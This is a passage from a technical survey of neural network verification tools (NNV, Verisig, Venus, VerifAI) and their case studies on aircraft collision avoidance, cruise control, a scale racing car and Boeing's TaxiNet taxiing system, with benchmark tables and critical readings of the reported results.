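| Approximate star | [-0.25, 0.75] |
| Exact stars | [0, 0.5] |

All four results are sound, but only the exact stars prove that y stays below 0.6. However, with N ReLUs, the exact method can produce up to 2^N stars, while the approximate method adds at most N coefficients and 3N constraints.

### Speed against false alarms

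Tran and colleagues measured this trade-off in 2020 on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, using properties 3 and 4, which forbid "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Each property is true of 42 networks and false of three. (The paper's text swaps the two verdicts, but its totals make clear which is which.) All tools ran on four cores of a desktop computer, and the times, now dated, are totals for all 45 networks.

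| Method | Property 3: proved safe | Time | Property 4: proved safe | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 42 | 28,454 s | 42 | 11,880 s |
| Marabou, early version | 42 | 19,466 s | 42 | 8,470 s |
| ReluVal | 42 | 416 s | 42 | 27 s |
| NNV, exact stars | 42 | 1,371 s | 42 | 470 s |
| NNV, approximate star | 29 | 52 s | 32 | 19 s |
| NNV, zonotope | 2 | 3 s | 1 | 5 s |

The approximate star was hundreds of times faster than Reluplex, but it raised false alarms, failing to confirm 13 safe networks for property 3 and 10 for property 4. ReluVal, an earlier tool based on intervals, settled every case and was three times as fast as NNV's exact star on property 3 and 17 times as fast on property 4.

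Running the approximate star method first, and the exact one only on the networks it leaves undecided, would save very little time, judging by the times for individual networks. For property 3, the 16 undecided networks took up 1,171 of the exact method's 1,371 seconds, so the combination would have saved about 11 percent. This is probably because those networks have many ReLUs whose inputs can be either positive or negative, which both loosen the approximation and increase the number of stars the exact method has to compute.

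The approximate method spends much of its time solving linear programs to find how far each neuron's value can range. Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues (2023) added "relaxed" methods in *NNV 2.0* that skip some of these programs and use rougher estimates instead. On property 3, skipping a quarter of them cut the number of proofs from 29 to 8, while the computing time fell only from 0.64 to 0.62 seconds. That is a bad tradeoff for small networks, but the relaxed methods were meant for large image networks, which have far more linear programs to skip.

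### From vectors to images

Tran, Bak and colleagues extended the method to image classifiers in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020). An ImageStar is a star whose center and basis vectors are images, so it can represent a photograph together with every allowed change to it. The researchers used ImageStars to analyze VGG16, the large classifier that also appears in VNN-COMP, and the related VGG19.

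The researchers took photographs of bell peppers and, for each one, computed a small change that makes the network misclassify it. They then added a fixed fraction of that change, such as 95 percent, and checked whether the network still classified the image as a bell pepper when the fraction grew by up to one ten-millionth. For most of the settings they tried on one photograph, both star methods proved that it did, often in about a minute. With 98 percent of the change, the exact method found an image that VGG19 classified as a strawberry, while the approximate method returned only "unknown".

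As in the competition, the networks' size makes the result sound stronger than it is. Each input set was a tiny line segment, with one basis image, in a space of about 150,000 dimensions. Tran and colleagues call the input set's size the most important factor in performance.

### Closing the loop: adaptive cruise control

For a vehicle, NNV alternates between the network and a model of the vehicle's motion, which control engineers call the plant. It starts with a set that contains every possible starting state and repeats the following steps in each control period:

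1. Compute what the controller can receive as input in those states.
2. Pass that set through the network to get every possible command.
3. Apply the commands to the vehicle model to get every state at the end of the period.

At the end of each period, NNV checks whether the set includes an unsafe state, then starts the next period from that set.

Stars have an advantage here because states and commands share coefficients. Suppose a car's position error p lies in [0, 1] and the controller commands a correction u = -p. The new error, p + u, is always zero. A tool that tracks only the two ranges adds [0, 1] to [-1, 0] and gets [-1, 1], because it allows impossible pairs such as p = 0 with u = -1. In a star, both values use the same coefficient t, with p = 0.5 + 0.5t and u = -0.5 - 0.5t, so their sum is zero for every t.

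If the vehicle model is linear, NNV can compute the exact reachable set, but the number of stars grows from one period to the next. If each star split into only three every period, there would be about 7 × 10^23 stars after 50 periods. The approximate method avoids this growth by replacing all the stars at the end of each period with the smallest box that contains them, which loses some precision. For nonlinear models, NNV uses zonotopes and CORA, an existing toolbox.

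The 2020 case study was about adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a set speed unless it gets too close to the car ahead. The controller was a ReLU network with five layers of 20 neurons each that issued a command every 0.1 seconds. At the start, the car is traveling at 30 to 30.5 meters per second, 59 to 62 meters behind a lead car that suddenly brakes at 5 meters per second squared. For the next five seconds, the gap has to stay above 10 meters plus the distance the car covers in 1.4 seconds. This required gap is at most 52.7 meters at the start, so the car has at least 6 meters to spare.

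With a linear vehicle model, NNV proved the system safe when the lead car started at 27 to 30 meters per second, taking about 10 seconds for each one-meter-per-second band. It found the system unsafe in the three bands from 24 to 27. Each unsafe result reflects an actual violation, because when the reachable set touches the limit, NNV simulates 1,000 random starts and reports "unsafe" only if one of them breaks the requirement.

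Tran and colleagues then added a small friction term, which made the model nonlinear. All six bands became unsafe, and each took 278 to 372 seconds to analyze. The researchers called the unsafe results surprising and noted that the network had been trained on the linear model. They also warned that controllers trained in simulation may fail on real vehicles, since no simulator matches the real system exactly.

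Friction may not be the whole explanation. At 30 meters per second, the added term lowers a car's acceleration by only about 0.045 meters per second squared. This reduces the distance the car travels in five seconds by roughly half a meter, and the term slows both cars. Either the linear proof held by a margin too thin to be of much use on a real road, or something else differed between the two analyses.

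Manzanas Lopez and colleagues analyzed cruise control again in 2023. They used a controller of the same size but modeled the vehicle with a neural ODE, a network that supplies the rates of change in a differential equation. Using NNV 2.0, they proved that the car kept its distance for the five seconds analyzed. This result does not overturn the earlier one, because the vehicle model was different.

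### From NNV 2.0 to NNV3

Besides neural ODEs, NNV 2.0 added recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one input to the next, and segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a camera, medical or sonar image. The current version is from September 2026. Its paper, *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), treats all the tool's sets as versions of one template with a center, a basis and linear constraints. The versions differ in the kind of object the star contains.

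VolumeStar handles short videos or three-dimensional medical scans. For seven of ten four-frame videos of handwritten digits, NNV3 proved that small changes to the pixels could not alter the classification. It left the other three undecided. GraphStar handles networks that work on graphs. Its demonstration used networks that estimate voltages in a standard 24-node model of a power grid.

ModelStar lets the network's own weights vary. This matters for vehicles because engineers often round weights to fit a network on a small computer, and a proof about the original weights does not automatically apply to the rounded ones. Tumlin and colleagues tested a digit classifier with five hidden layers by letting every weight in one layer move by up to 0.2 percent of that layer's range, which corresponds to the rounding error of 8-bit storage. For one of the layers, ModelStar proved that the classification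 of 69 of 100 images would not change, compared with 13 for an earlier method called Certificated-Robust.

Both methods left the remaining images undecided. ModelStar also cannot yet verify a compressed network as it would run on a vehicle. It does not model rounding during the calculation itself, and it slows down considerably when several layers, or very wide ones, vary at once. NNV3 as a whole does not yet support attention, the central mechanism in language models and many recent vision networks.

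### A guarantee from random samples

For networks too large for even the approximate star method, NNV3 has a mode based on conformal inference, a statistical technique that uses a ranked list of observed errors to bound future ones. The tool first runs the network on random inputs from the allowed range and fits a simpler model to the results. Next, it draws a fresh calibration sample and records how far the simpler model's output is from the network's on each input. It then computes the simpler model's reachable set and enlarges it by one of the largest errors on the list.

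Tumlin and colleagues tried this on TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in pictures. They picked three of the benchmark's 72 properties at random, and the tool reported that all three held, using about two minutes and 9,230 calibration samples for each. The guarantee is that, with at least 99.9 percent confidence, the computed set contains the network's output for at least 99.9 percent of inputs drawn in the same way as the samples.

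This guarantee depends on the size of the calibration sample. When the tool takes the second-largest of 9,230 calibration errors as its bound, only one error is larger. If the set actually missed more than one input in 1,000, more than nine errors would exceed the bound on average. The chance of drawing a sample with only one would be just under one in 1,000, and 9,230 is the smallest sample size for which this is true.

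This mode is best understood as well-organized testing rather than proof of the kind the other star methods give. The set it computes is not an over-approximation, so the network may have an unsafe output outside it. The guarantee also covers only inputs drawn at random in the same way as the samples. Attackers do not choose inputs at random, and random noise on thousands of pixels almost never resembles a carefully designed attack. The mode provides a precise guarantee about typical inputs for networks on which sound methods would never finish, but it cannot rule out the rare failures that led DARPA to look beyond testing.

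### Comparison with MathWorks' library

NNV runs in MATLAB, a programming environment made by MathWorks, which also sells a verification library. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared NNV with that library in 2023 on properties 3 and 4 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 90 questions in all. NNV's exact method settled all of them and its approximate method settled 74 percent, while the library settled 18 percent. The library was faster, taking 0.14 seconds compared with 0.64 for NNV's approximate method.

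Tumlin and colleagues repeated the exercise with the library's second release of 2025:

| Benchmark | MathWorks library | NNV3, approximate methods |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 40 questions | 0 proofs, 4 counterexamples | 19 proofs, 6 counterexamples |
| Control networks, 50 questions | 20 proofs, 11 counterexamples | 32 proofs, 14 counterexamples |
| Aircraft engine life, 62 questions | 10 proofs, 47 counterexamples | 10 proofs, 47 counterexamples |
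| Digit classifier, 25 images at each of 4 noise levels | All proved, about 10 s at each level | All proved, 6 to 35 s depending on the level |

The library did badly on ACAS Xu partly because its more precise method could only check whether a classification stays the same, so the library had to use interval bounds for other properties. MathWorks now also offers α,β-CROWN, so the comparison is of little use for judging what a customer can buy today.

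In the same test, run in 2026, NNV's exact method unexpectedly ran past the 900-second limit on 9 of 20 networks. In 2020, on an older computer, it had settled property 3 for every network in less than 400 seconds. The reason is unclear, but the result suggests that research tools don't always get faster with each version.

### Who paid for it

DARPA has supported all three versions of NNV, although not always through the same contract:

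| Version | Funders acknowledged |
|---|---|
| NNV (2020) | DARPA, Air Force Office of Scientific Research, National Science Foundation |
| NNV 2.0 (2023) | DARPA, Air Force Office of Scientific Research, National Science Foundation |
| NNV3 (2026) | DARPA, Department of Energy, National Science Foundation |

The 2020 and 2023 papers cite a DARPA contract whose number dates it to fiscal year 2018, when research under Assured Autonomy began. NNV 2.0 also cites a 2023 DARPA contract, the only one NNV3 mentions. Development of the tool has therefore continued after the program that funded its early work ended, though it still depends on federal research money.

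## Verisig: treating a neural network as a physical process

Verisig is a tool for closed-loop verification of a neural network and the vehicle it steers. Radoslav Ivanov, James Weimer, Rajeev Alur, George Pappas and Insup Lee developed it at the University of Pennsylvania. Existing programs could analyze a vehicle's motion, but they worked on differential equations and did not accept neural networks. NNV uses one method for the network and another for the vehicle, and passes sets between them. Verisig instead rewrites the network as differential equations, so that one existing program can analyze both.

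The original paper, *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018), acknowledges a joint contract from DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, as well as money from the Navy and the National Science Foundation. The university also worked on the program's underwater vehicle.

### A neuron as a differential equation

The translation works for neurons with a smooth response, so it does not cover ReLU networks. Its main case is the sigmoid function, which turns any number x into a value between 0 and 1:

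sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(-x))

Here x is the weighted sum of a neuron's inputs. The same output can be reached by starting at 0.5 and following a differential equation for one unit of time:

g(0) = 0.5

dg/dt = x g (1 - g)

g(1) = sigmoid(x)

This works because the sigmoid's slope at any point is s × (1 - s), where s is its value there, so g(t) = sigmoid(t x) satisfies the equation. The time t is artificial, and no time passes for the vehicle as t increases.

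For x = 2, g starts at 0.5 and rises at a rate of 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. At t = 0.5, g is about 0.73 and the rate has dropped to 0.39. At t = 1, g is about 0.88, which is sigmoid(2). If x could be anything from 1.9 to 2.1, the tool would follow all the corresponding curves together and compute that the output lies between about 0.870 and 0.891.

Existing tools can handle the equation fairly easily because it contains only multiplication and subtraction. A similar equation produces tanh, which resembles the sigmoid but ranges from -1 to 1.

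### From neurons to a hybrid system

A hybrid system is a model that combines continuous change with sudden switches. It has a finite number of modes, each with its own differential equations, and rules for when it may switch from one mode to another. A switch can also reset some of the variables. In a model of a heater with a thermostat, for example, the temperature follows one equation while the heater is on and another while it is off, and the thermostat switches between them at set temperatures.

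Verisig gives each layer of the network its own mode. In the first mode, all the neurons in the first layer evolve from 0.5 for one unit of artificial time. The system then switches to the next mode, computes the new weighted sums from the values the neurons have reached, and resets every g to 0.5. After the last layer, the system passes the command to the vehicle model, which moves the vehicle until the next control step.

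The layers reuse the same variables, so a network with N neurons per layer needs about 2N variables, however many layers it has. The translation is exact, so all the approximation comes from Flow*, the hybrid-system tool that Ivanov and colleagues used to compute the reachable sets.

They also proved that an algorithm could in principle settle every question about such a network if it has a single hidden layer and its weights meet mild conditions. The same holds for deeper networks if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. Flow* is not complete in this sense, so Verisig is sound but may return "unknown".

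### Taylor models and the growth of error

Flow* describes sets with Taylor models. A Taylor model of a function is a polynomial together with an interval that is certain to contain the polynomial's error. For inputs from -1 to 1, for example, the sigmoid equals

0.5 + 0.25x, plus or minus 0.021

The polynomial preserves the relationship between quantities that depend on the same input, much as the shared coefficients of a star set do. Suppose two identical neurons receive the same x and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is zero. Interval bounds give a range of ±0.46 because they don't account for the shared input. With Taylor models, the two polynomials cancel, leaving a range of ±0.042.

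The method's main weakness is that the error intervals do not cancel. If 20 neurons each have an error of up to e, a neuron that adds their outputs with weights of size 1 receives an error of up to 20e. The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so the error in the output can still be 5e, plus the new error from approximating that neuron. Two such layers could enlarge an error 25 times.

The error also compounds from one control step to the next. If each step increased it by only 10 percent, it would grow almost 800-fold in 70 steps. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2022) points out that when a tool uses different kinds of sets for the network and the vehicle, each conversion between them loses information about how the variables depend on each other, and the accumulated error quickly makes the result useless.

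The simplest remedy is to split the starting set into small pieces and verify each one separately. This keeps the sets narrow, but the number of pieces can become very large if the vehicle has many state variables.

### The first case studies

Ivanov and colleagues tried Verisig on two simulated problems. In Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement learning problem, a car with a weak engine has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the other. In the second problem, a quadrotor drone had to stay within 0.32 meters of a planned path to avoid obstacles.

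| | Mountain Car | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 2 hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons | 2 hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons |
| Variables in the vehicle model | 2 | 6 |
| Horizon | Up to 112 control steps | 30 control steps |
| Pieces of the starting set proved | 12 of 13 | 16 of 16 |
| Time per proved piece | 8 to 24 minutes | 11 to 59 minutes |

Researchers normally consider Mountain Car solved when a controller averages at least 90 points over 100 trials with random starts, but a controller can easily meet that standard and still score below 90 from some starting positions. Ivanov and colleagues required at least 90 points from every starting position. Verisig could not prove this for the leftmost section of the starting range, and when they simulated the car from the far end of that section, it scored only 88.

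The quadrotor took longer mainly because its network chose among eight fixed commands. Whenever the reachable set allowed more than one command, Verisig had to follow each one separately.

Ivanov and colleagues also compared Verisig, on networks alone, with a method that replaces each sigmoid with about 100 line segments and uses the commercial solver Gurobi. Gurobi was faster on networks that were small or had few layers, but its computing time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's grew linearly.

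### The racing car

Neither case study involved a real vehicle, but the team's next one did. *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019), presented at a conference in 2020, used the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car. The experiment is among the most informative in this field because the researchers drove the car with the same networks they had tried to verify.

The car drove through a hallway with a right-angle turn. Its only sensor was a lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest surface along many laser rays. Ten times a second, the network used these distances to compute a steering angle of up to 15 degrees in either direction. Constant throttle gave the car a top speed of about 2.4 meters per second.

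The property to prove was that the car never comes within 0.3 meters of a wall during the first seven seconds if it starts anywhere in a 20-centimeter-wide strip in the middle of the hallway. Seven seconds is enough for the car to take the turn and get roughly halfway down the next hallway.

The researchers had to model the lidar as well as the car. Their model computes where each ray hits a wall, which causes two difficulties. Near a corner, a ray may hit one wall or another depending on the car's exact position, so Verisig has to follow both cases. When a ray is almost parallel to a wall, a slight uncertainty in the car's heading causes a large uncertainty in the measured distance. The network accounted for only about 10 percent of the computing time, and most of the rest went to the models of the car and its lidar.

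A full scan has 1,081 rays, far too many for Verisig, so the team trained 12 networks that used 21 rays. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 tanh neurons. The team trained half of them with DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and half with TD3, a later variant designed to make training more stable.

Verisig proved the property for seven of the 12 networks by cutting the starting strip into slices 0.2 or 0.5 centimeters wide. Each network took between 42 and 115 hours of processor time, calculated by multiplying the average time per slice by the number of slices. For one network with 41 rays, Verisig finished 98 of the 100 slices, and the team stopped the remaining two slices after 24 hours. Verisig could not verify either of the networks with 61 rays.

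The researchers then drove the real car with each of the 12 networks, ten times with most of the hallway's reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. They counted a run as unsafe only if the car hit a wall.

| Networks | Crashes, reflective surfaces covered | Crashes, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, proved (2 networks) | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| DDPG, not proved (4) | 4 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
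| TD3, proved (5) | 4 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| TD3, not proved (1) | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| All 12 networks | 11 of 120 | 44 of 120 |

One of the networks that Verisig had proved safe crashed in all ten runs in the unmodified hallway. The proof was still correct, because it was about a model in which every lidar ray returns the true distance. In the real hallway, some rays bounced off shiny surfaces, so the lidar reported open space where there was a wall. Ivanov and colleagues blamed these lidar faults for the crashes, including those in the covered hallway, where some reflections remained.

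They supported this explanation with simulations that dropped five random rays near the turn. The share of safe runs fell to 24 percent for the network that had crashed every time, while a TD3 network was still safe in 83 percent of runs. But they could not train a network that reliably handled missing rays.

In the covered hallway, networks with a proof crashed in 6 of 70 runs and networks without one crashed in 5 of 50, about the same rate. These results show that the model was fairly accurate when reflections were rare, but not that a proof helped to identify the safer networks. Ivanov and colleagues describe verification there as "strongly correlated with safe performance", which is a stronger claim than their figures support.

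The training algorithm was a much better predictor of crashes. In the unmodified hallway, the DDPG networks crashed in 38 of 60 runs and the TD3 networks in 6 of 60. The difficulty of the proof might also have predicted crashes, because Verisig needed narrower slices for the two DDPG networks it verified than for the five TD3 ones. But with so few networks, it is hard to separate this from the effect of the training algorithm.

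### Verisig 2.0

*Verisig 2.0*, published in 2021 by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, describes a faster version of the tool. This version computes a Taylor model of each neuron's function directly and passes the result to the next layer, instead of using the differential equation that distinguished the original tool. The team had already made this change in an intermediate version, and 2.0 added ways to slow the growth of error.

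One technique is preconditioning. Suppose two quantities are always equal, so their possible values form a diagonal line. The smallest upright box around that line is a square, which contains many impossible pairs. If the tool first rotates its coordinates so that one axis runs along the line, the box fits exactly. Verisig 2.0 rotates its coordinates in this way at every layer, choosing the direction from the linear terms of the polynomials.

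Another is shrink wrapping, which absorbs the error interval into the polynomial. The Taylor model 0.5 + 0.25x ± 0.021 covers values from 0.229 to 0.771. The tool can replace it with 0.5 + 0.271z, where z is a new variable between -1 and 1. The range is the same but there is no separate error interval, so later steps can track the whole set with polynomials. This loses the connection to x, so Verisig 2.0 does it only when the error exceeds both one millionth and 1 percent of the set's total range.

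Verisig 2.0 can also process the neurons of a layer in parallel. Ivanov and colleagues compared it with other tools on ten control problems, using 17 networks. Verisig 2.0 proved the required property for 16 of them, and the earlier Verisig for 11. ReachNN*, a tool that fits polynomials to sampled outputs, proved the property for 9 of the 13 networks it could attempt. NNV proved it for none of those 13, mainly because its star sets work best with ReLU networks and the 13 had sigmoid or tanh neurons.

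On one half-centimeter slice of the racing car problem, verification time fell from more than 14 hours to 57 minutes. Parallel processing contributed little, since a single core needed only 61 minutes. It helped much more on a Mountain Car network with 200 neurons per layer, where 40 cores cut the time from 72 minutes to 21. None of these improvements addressed the reflections that had caused the real crashes.

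### ARCH-COMP and the state of closed-loop verification

Developers of closed-loop tools compare them each year in ARCH-COMP, a competition attached to a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. The category for neural network controllers began in 2019, and the Assured Autonomy tools portal includes the category's first report, *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*. The organizers call the competition "friendly" because they do not rank the tools. Developers tune their own tools for each problem, and all the tools run on the same server.

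According to *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), four tools took part in the latest round. The table gives the results for three of them. Some of the 12 benchmarks have several variants, and only CORA's developers reported results for all of them.

| Tool | Developers | Proved | Found a violation | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Technical University of Munich | 14, one with a reduced starting set | 7 | 2 |
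| CROWN-Reach | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | Researchers in Mexico, Uruguay and Denmark | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The fourth, immrax from Georgia Tech, assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its results are not directly comparable. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) records that NNV took part in 2025. NNV did not take part in 2026, although Vanderbilt researchers helped write that year's report with DARPA support.

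Current tools are much faster than Verisig was. In the TORA benchmark, a controller steadies a cart on a spring by swinging a weight. Verisig took 136 seconds on this benchmark with a sigmoid network of three layers of 20 neurons, and Verisig 2.0 took 50 seconds on 40 cores. In 2026 JuliaReach solved a problem with the same starting set, goal and network size in 0.15 seconds, though on different hardware.

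Two benchmarks remain largely unsolved. In one, a spacecraft approaches another for docking and must stay below a speed limit that depends on the distance between them. Neither CORA nor JuliaReach could determine whether it does. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit. The starting conditions also leave very little margin, since in the worst case the spacecraft begins at 0.396 meters per second with a limit of 0.403. JuliaReach succeeded when its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

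The other is CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole. The network makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, or about 500 in the ten seconds to be verified, and error accumulates with each one. CORA proved the property only after its developers reduced all four starting ranges to 40 percent of their original width, which leaves less than 3 percent of the original set.

A violation does not always mean that the network is at fault. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises pilots to climb or descend. In its benchmark, a descending aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and must stay at least 100 feet above it for ten seconds. The tools found violations at the two fastest rates of descent, 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second. But no network could have met the requirement at these rates, because from 129 feet, even the strongest upward acceleration the benchmark allows leaves the aircraft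 less than 100 feet above the intruder after two seconds.

The networks in these benchmarks are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, while even the reduced racing car problem had 21 inputs. The set of problems the tools could solve barely changed between 2025 and 2026, and most of the progress was in speed.

These proofs also cover only a fixed length of time, such as seven seconds. Other methods can remove this limit. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a modeled highway car with a neural controller avoids collisions however long the trip lasts. Their model covers a single lane, with cars ahead or behind. They also found inconsistencies between the written specification and the simulator supplied with the problem, and numerous counterexamples that pointed to faults in the training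 environment.

Verisig appears inactive. Its developers helped write the competition's reports in 2019 and 2021, but the 2025 and 2026 reports mention it only as an earlier participant. Later tools use the same approach. *POLAR-Express* (2023) also passes Taylor models through a network layer by layer, and its developers report that it was faster and more precise than six other tools. CROWN-Reach uses Flow* to analyze the vehicle, as the Pennsylvania team did in 2018.

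## Boeing's taxiing aircraft

TaxiNet, the neural network in Boeing's testbed, is part of an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the painted centerline of a runway or taxiway. Its input is a whole color photograph, which is far larger than the 61 lidar distances that kept Verisig from verifying a racing car's network. No tool at the time could prove that such a system was safe from the camera to the wheels. Three groups of researchers instead searched the system for failures, analyzed simplified versions of it, and added monitors to it.

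### TaxiNet and its requirement

A forward-facing camera on the aircraft's right wing supplies images to the neural network. From each image, the network estimates the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centerline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centerline). A conventional, hand-coded controller turns these two numbers into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020).

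*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes a 24-layer version of the network. Each input image is 360 by 200 pixels and contains 216,000 numbers. On 11,108 images that Boeing supplied, this version's estimates were off by an average of 1.2 meters and 7.9 degrees.

The controller corrects its course with every new estimate, so errors that vary from image to image partly cancel. A persistent error shifts the aircraft's path. For example, if the network's estimate is always 2 meters too far to the left, the controller steers right until the estimate is zero, and the aircraft taxis 2 meters to the right of the line.

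Boeing provided a small test aircraft and an "Iron Bird" simulation based on X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator. X-Plane renders what the camera would see and computes how the aircraft moves, so researchers can run the whole control loop without an aircraft. Nearly all the published numbers come from simulation.

### Searching for failures with VerifAI

Fremont and colleagues, at two University of California campuses and Boeing, used the Berkeley toolkit VerifAI for falsification. Boeing gave the Berkeley team the network without revealing which images it had been trained on, so the team could not aim its tests at known gaps in the training data. After drawing its first conclusions, the team learned the training settings, trained its own copy of the network and repeated the experiments on that copy to produce the published figures.

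The team wrote a short program in Scenic, a language for describing scenarios, and VerifAI drew the conditions for each run from it:

- **Time:** any moment between 6 am and 6 pm.
- **Weather:** no rain in two-thirds of the runs, with any of six cloud types. In the rest, rain at 25 to 100 percent of the simulator's maximum, with clouds to match.
- **Position:** up to 8 meters to either side of the centerline, anywhere along 2,000 meters of runway.
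- **Heading:** up to 30 degrees off the runway's direction.

Each run lasted 30 seconds. Because most runs began away from the line, Fremont and colleagues relaxed the requirement. The aircraft had ten seconds to get within 1.5 meters of the line and then had to stay within that distance. This was physically possible from every starting point.

VerifAI gives each run a margin as well as a pass or fail. Here the margin is 1.5 meters minus the aircraft's greatest distance from the line after the first ten seconds. A greatest distance of 0.5 meters gives a margin of 1, and a greatest distance of 4 meters gives -2.5. A search algorithm can use the margin to distinguish a near miss from a large deviation and to look for worse cases nearby.

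In this experiment, random sampling was enough to find failures. Of more than 4,000 runs, only 55.2 percent met the requirement, and in 9.1 percent the aircraft left the runway. Fremont and colleagues then plotted the margin against each condition and found several causes of the failures.

The system consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim, and almost always succeeded in the late morning. It also failed where another runway crosses the test runway, about 1,450 meters along. The crossing interrupts the centerline and the edge markings, and aircraft that started near it veered off completely.

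The system's poor performance on clear afternoons was harder to explain. It did badly between 2 and 3 pm but very well at noon, when the picture was brightest. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. They ran the same scenario in the simulator with shadows switched off, which would be impossible at a real airport, and the erratic afternoon results disappeared.

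They also repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run passed, so the controller was sound and the network had caused all the failures.

Next, the team retrained the network on images drawn from the Scenic program. It used the same number of images as before, so any improvement came from more varied training data.

| Network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
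|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly drawn conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images of the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, but even the last network still usually strayed several meters at the crossing. It also did worse than the other retrained networks on the rest of the runway.

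Adding images of a known failure could even lower the success rate. When the team trained the 82 percent network further with 20 percent more images of ordinary conditions, its success rate rose to 85 percent. When the team instead added the same number of images from the crossing, the rate fell from 82 to 73 percent. Engineers who fix one fault by retraining therefore have to test everything again.

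Fremont and colleagues write that a 14 percent failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was a simple prototype never meant for deployment. The improvement was easier to achieve than it looks, because the training images and the test runs came from the same program and the same simulated runway. It shows that the original training data were too narrow, but it is much weaker evidence about performance at a different airport or with a real camera.

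### Proofs about two other Boeing networks

In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (2021), Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues used Imperial College's verifier Venus on two networks, neither of them TaxiNet, that Boeing had built for the program. One classifies obstacles in camera images and the other predicts collisions during landing.

Venus translates a network into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the small network from the earlier sections, h1 = ReLU(x + 0.5), and x + 0.5 lies between -0.5 and 1.5. The translation adds a switch d that is either 0 or 1:

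h1 ≥ 0

h1 ≥ x + 0.5

h1 ≤ 1.5d

h1 ≤ x + 0.5 + 0.5(1 - d)

These constraints force h1 to equal x + 0.5 when d = 1 and zero when d = 0. If d could take any value from 0 to 1, the constraints would reduce to the triangle that Marabou and NNV use. Venus solves the program with the commercial solver Gurobi and uses its own techniques to reduce the number of switch settings to consider.

The team checked local robustness, which means that if the network handles an input correctly, it gives the same answer for every input within a small distance ε of it.

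The obstacle classifier has about 100,000 neurons and takes color images of 255 by 255 pixels. Boeing trained it on vehicles and people, and it is supposed to report anything else, such as an airplane, as a novel object. The network was so large that Imperial had to rewrite part of Venus before it could set up the problem. The team then picked 20 correctly classified images and allowed two hours for each.

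| Largest change to any pixel value (ε) | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

These ranges are extremely small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, neighboring shades in an ordinary digital image are about 0.004 apart. None of the ranges covered by the 26 proofs would then include another image that an ordinary camera could record. At 0.01, or about two and a half shades, Venus found a counterexample for half of the images, including a vehicle that the network classified as a novel object. Boeing had also tuned the classifier to a false alarm rate of 20 percent and an overall error rate of 30 percent, and a proof that starts from a correctly classified image doesn't address those errors.

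The landing network is far smaller, with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. Its eight inputs are the position (two numbers), heading and speed of both the aircraft and another vehicle. If the network predicts a collision probability above 0.75, the aircraft abandons the landing and goes around. The network's last step is a sigmoid, which Venus does not support, so the team calculated the sigmoid input that produces 0.75. Venus can check against that value, about 1.10, instead.

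For 50 situations that had ended safely in simulation, Venus proved that changing the inputs by up to ε = 1.5 would not trigger a false alarm. For 50 that had ended in a collision, it proved that the network would still predict a collision in 48 cases when ε was 0.5 and in 45 when ε was 1.5. Each answer took less than a second. The same ε applies to positions, headings and speeds, so its practical meaning depends on how Boeing scaled the inputs.

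The failures are dangerous because the aircraft would continue its landing in situations close to a known collision. Kouvaros and colleagues suspect that some of these situations would not end in a collision, for example because the other vehicle is moving more slowly. This fits their finding that the network was most sensitive to that vehicle's speed. In those cases the property would be at fault, as with one of the ACAS Xu properties. Simulating the counterexamples would show which ones lead to collisions. Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023) later analyzed networks that estimate an aircraft's position and orientation during landing.

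### TaxiNet as a table of probabilities

Păsăreanu and colleagues did analyze TaxiNet in a closed loop, but they first replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network is wrong. They divided the aircraft's heading into three classes and its position into five bands across 16 meters of taxiway. Then they counted the network's estimates on the 11,108 images. These are the counts for heading:

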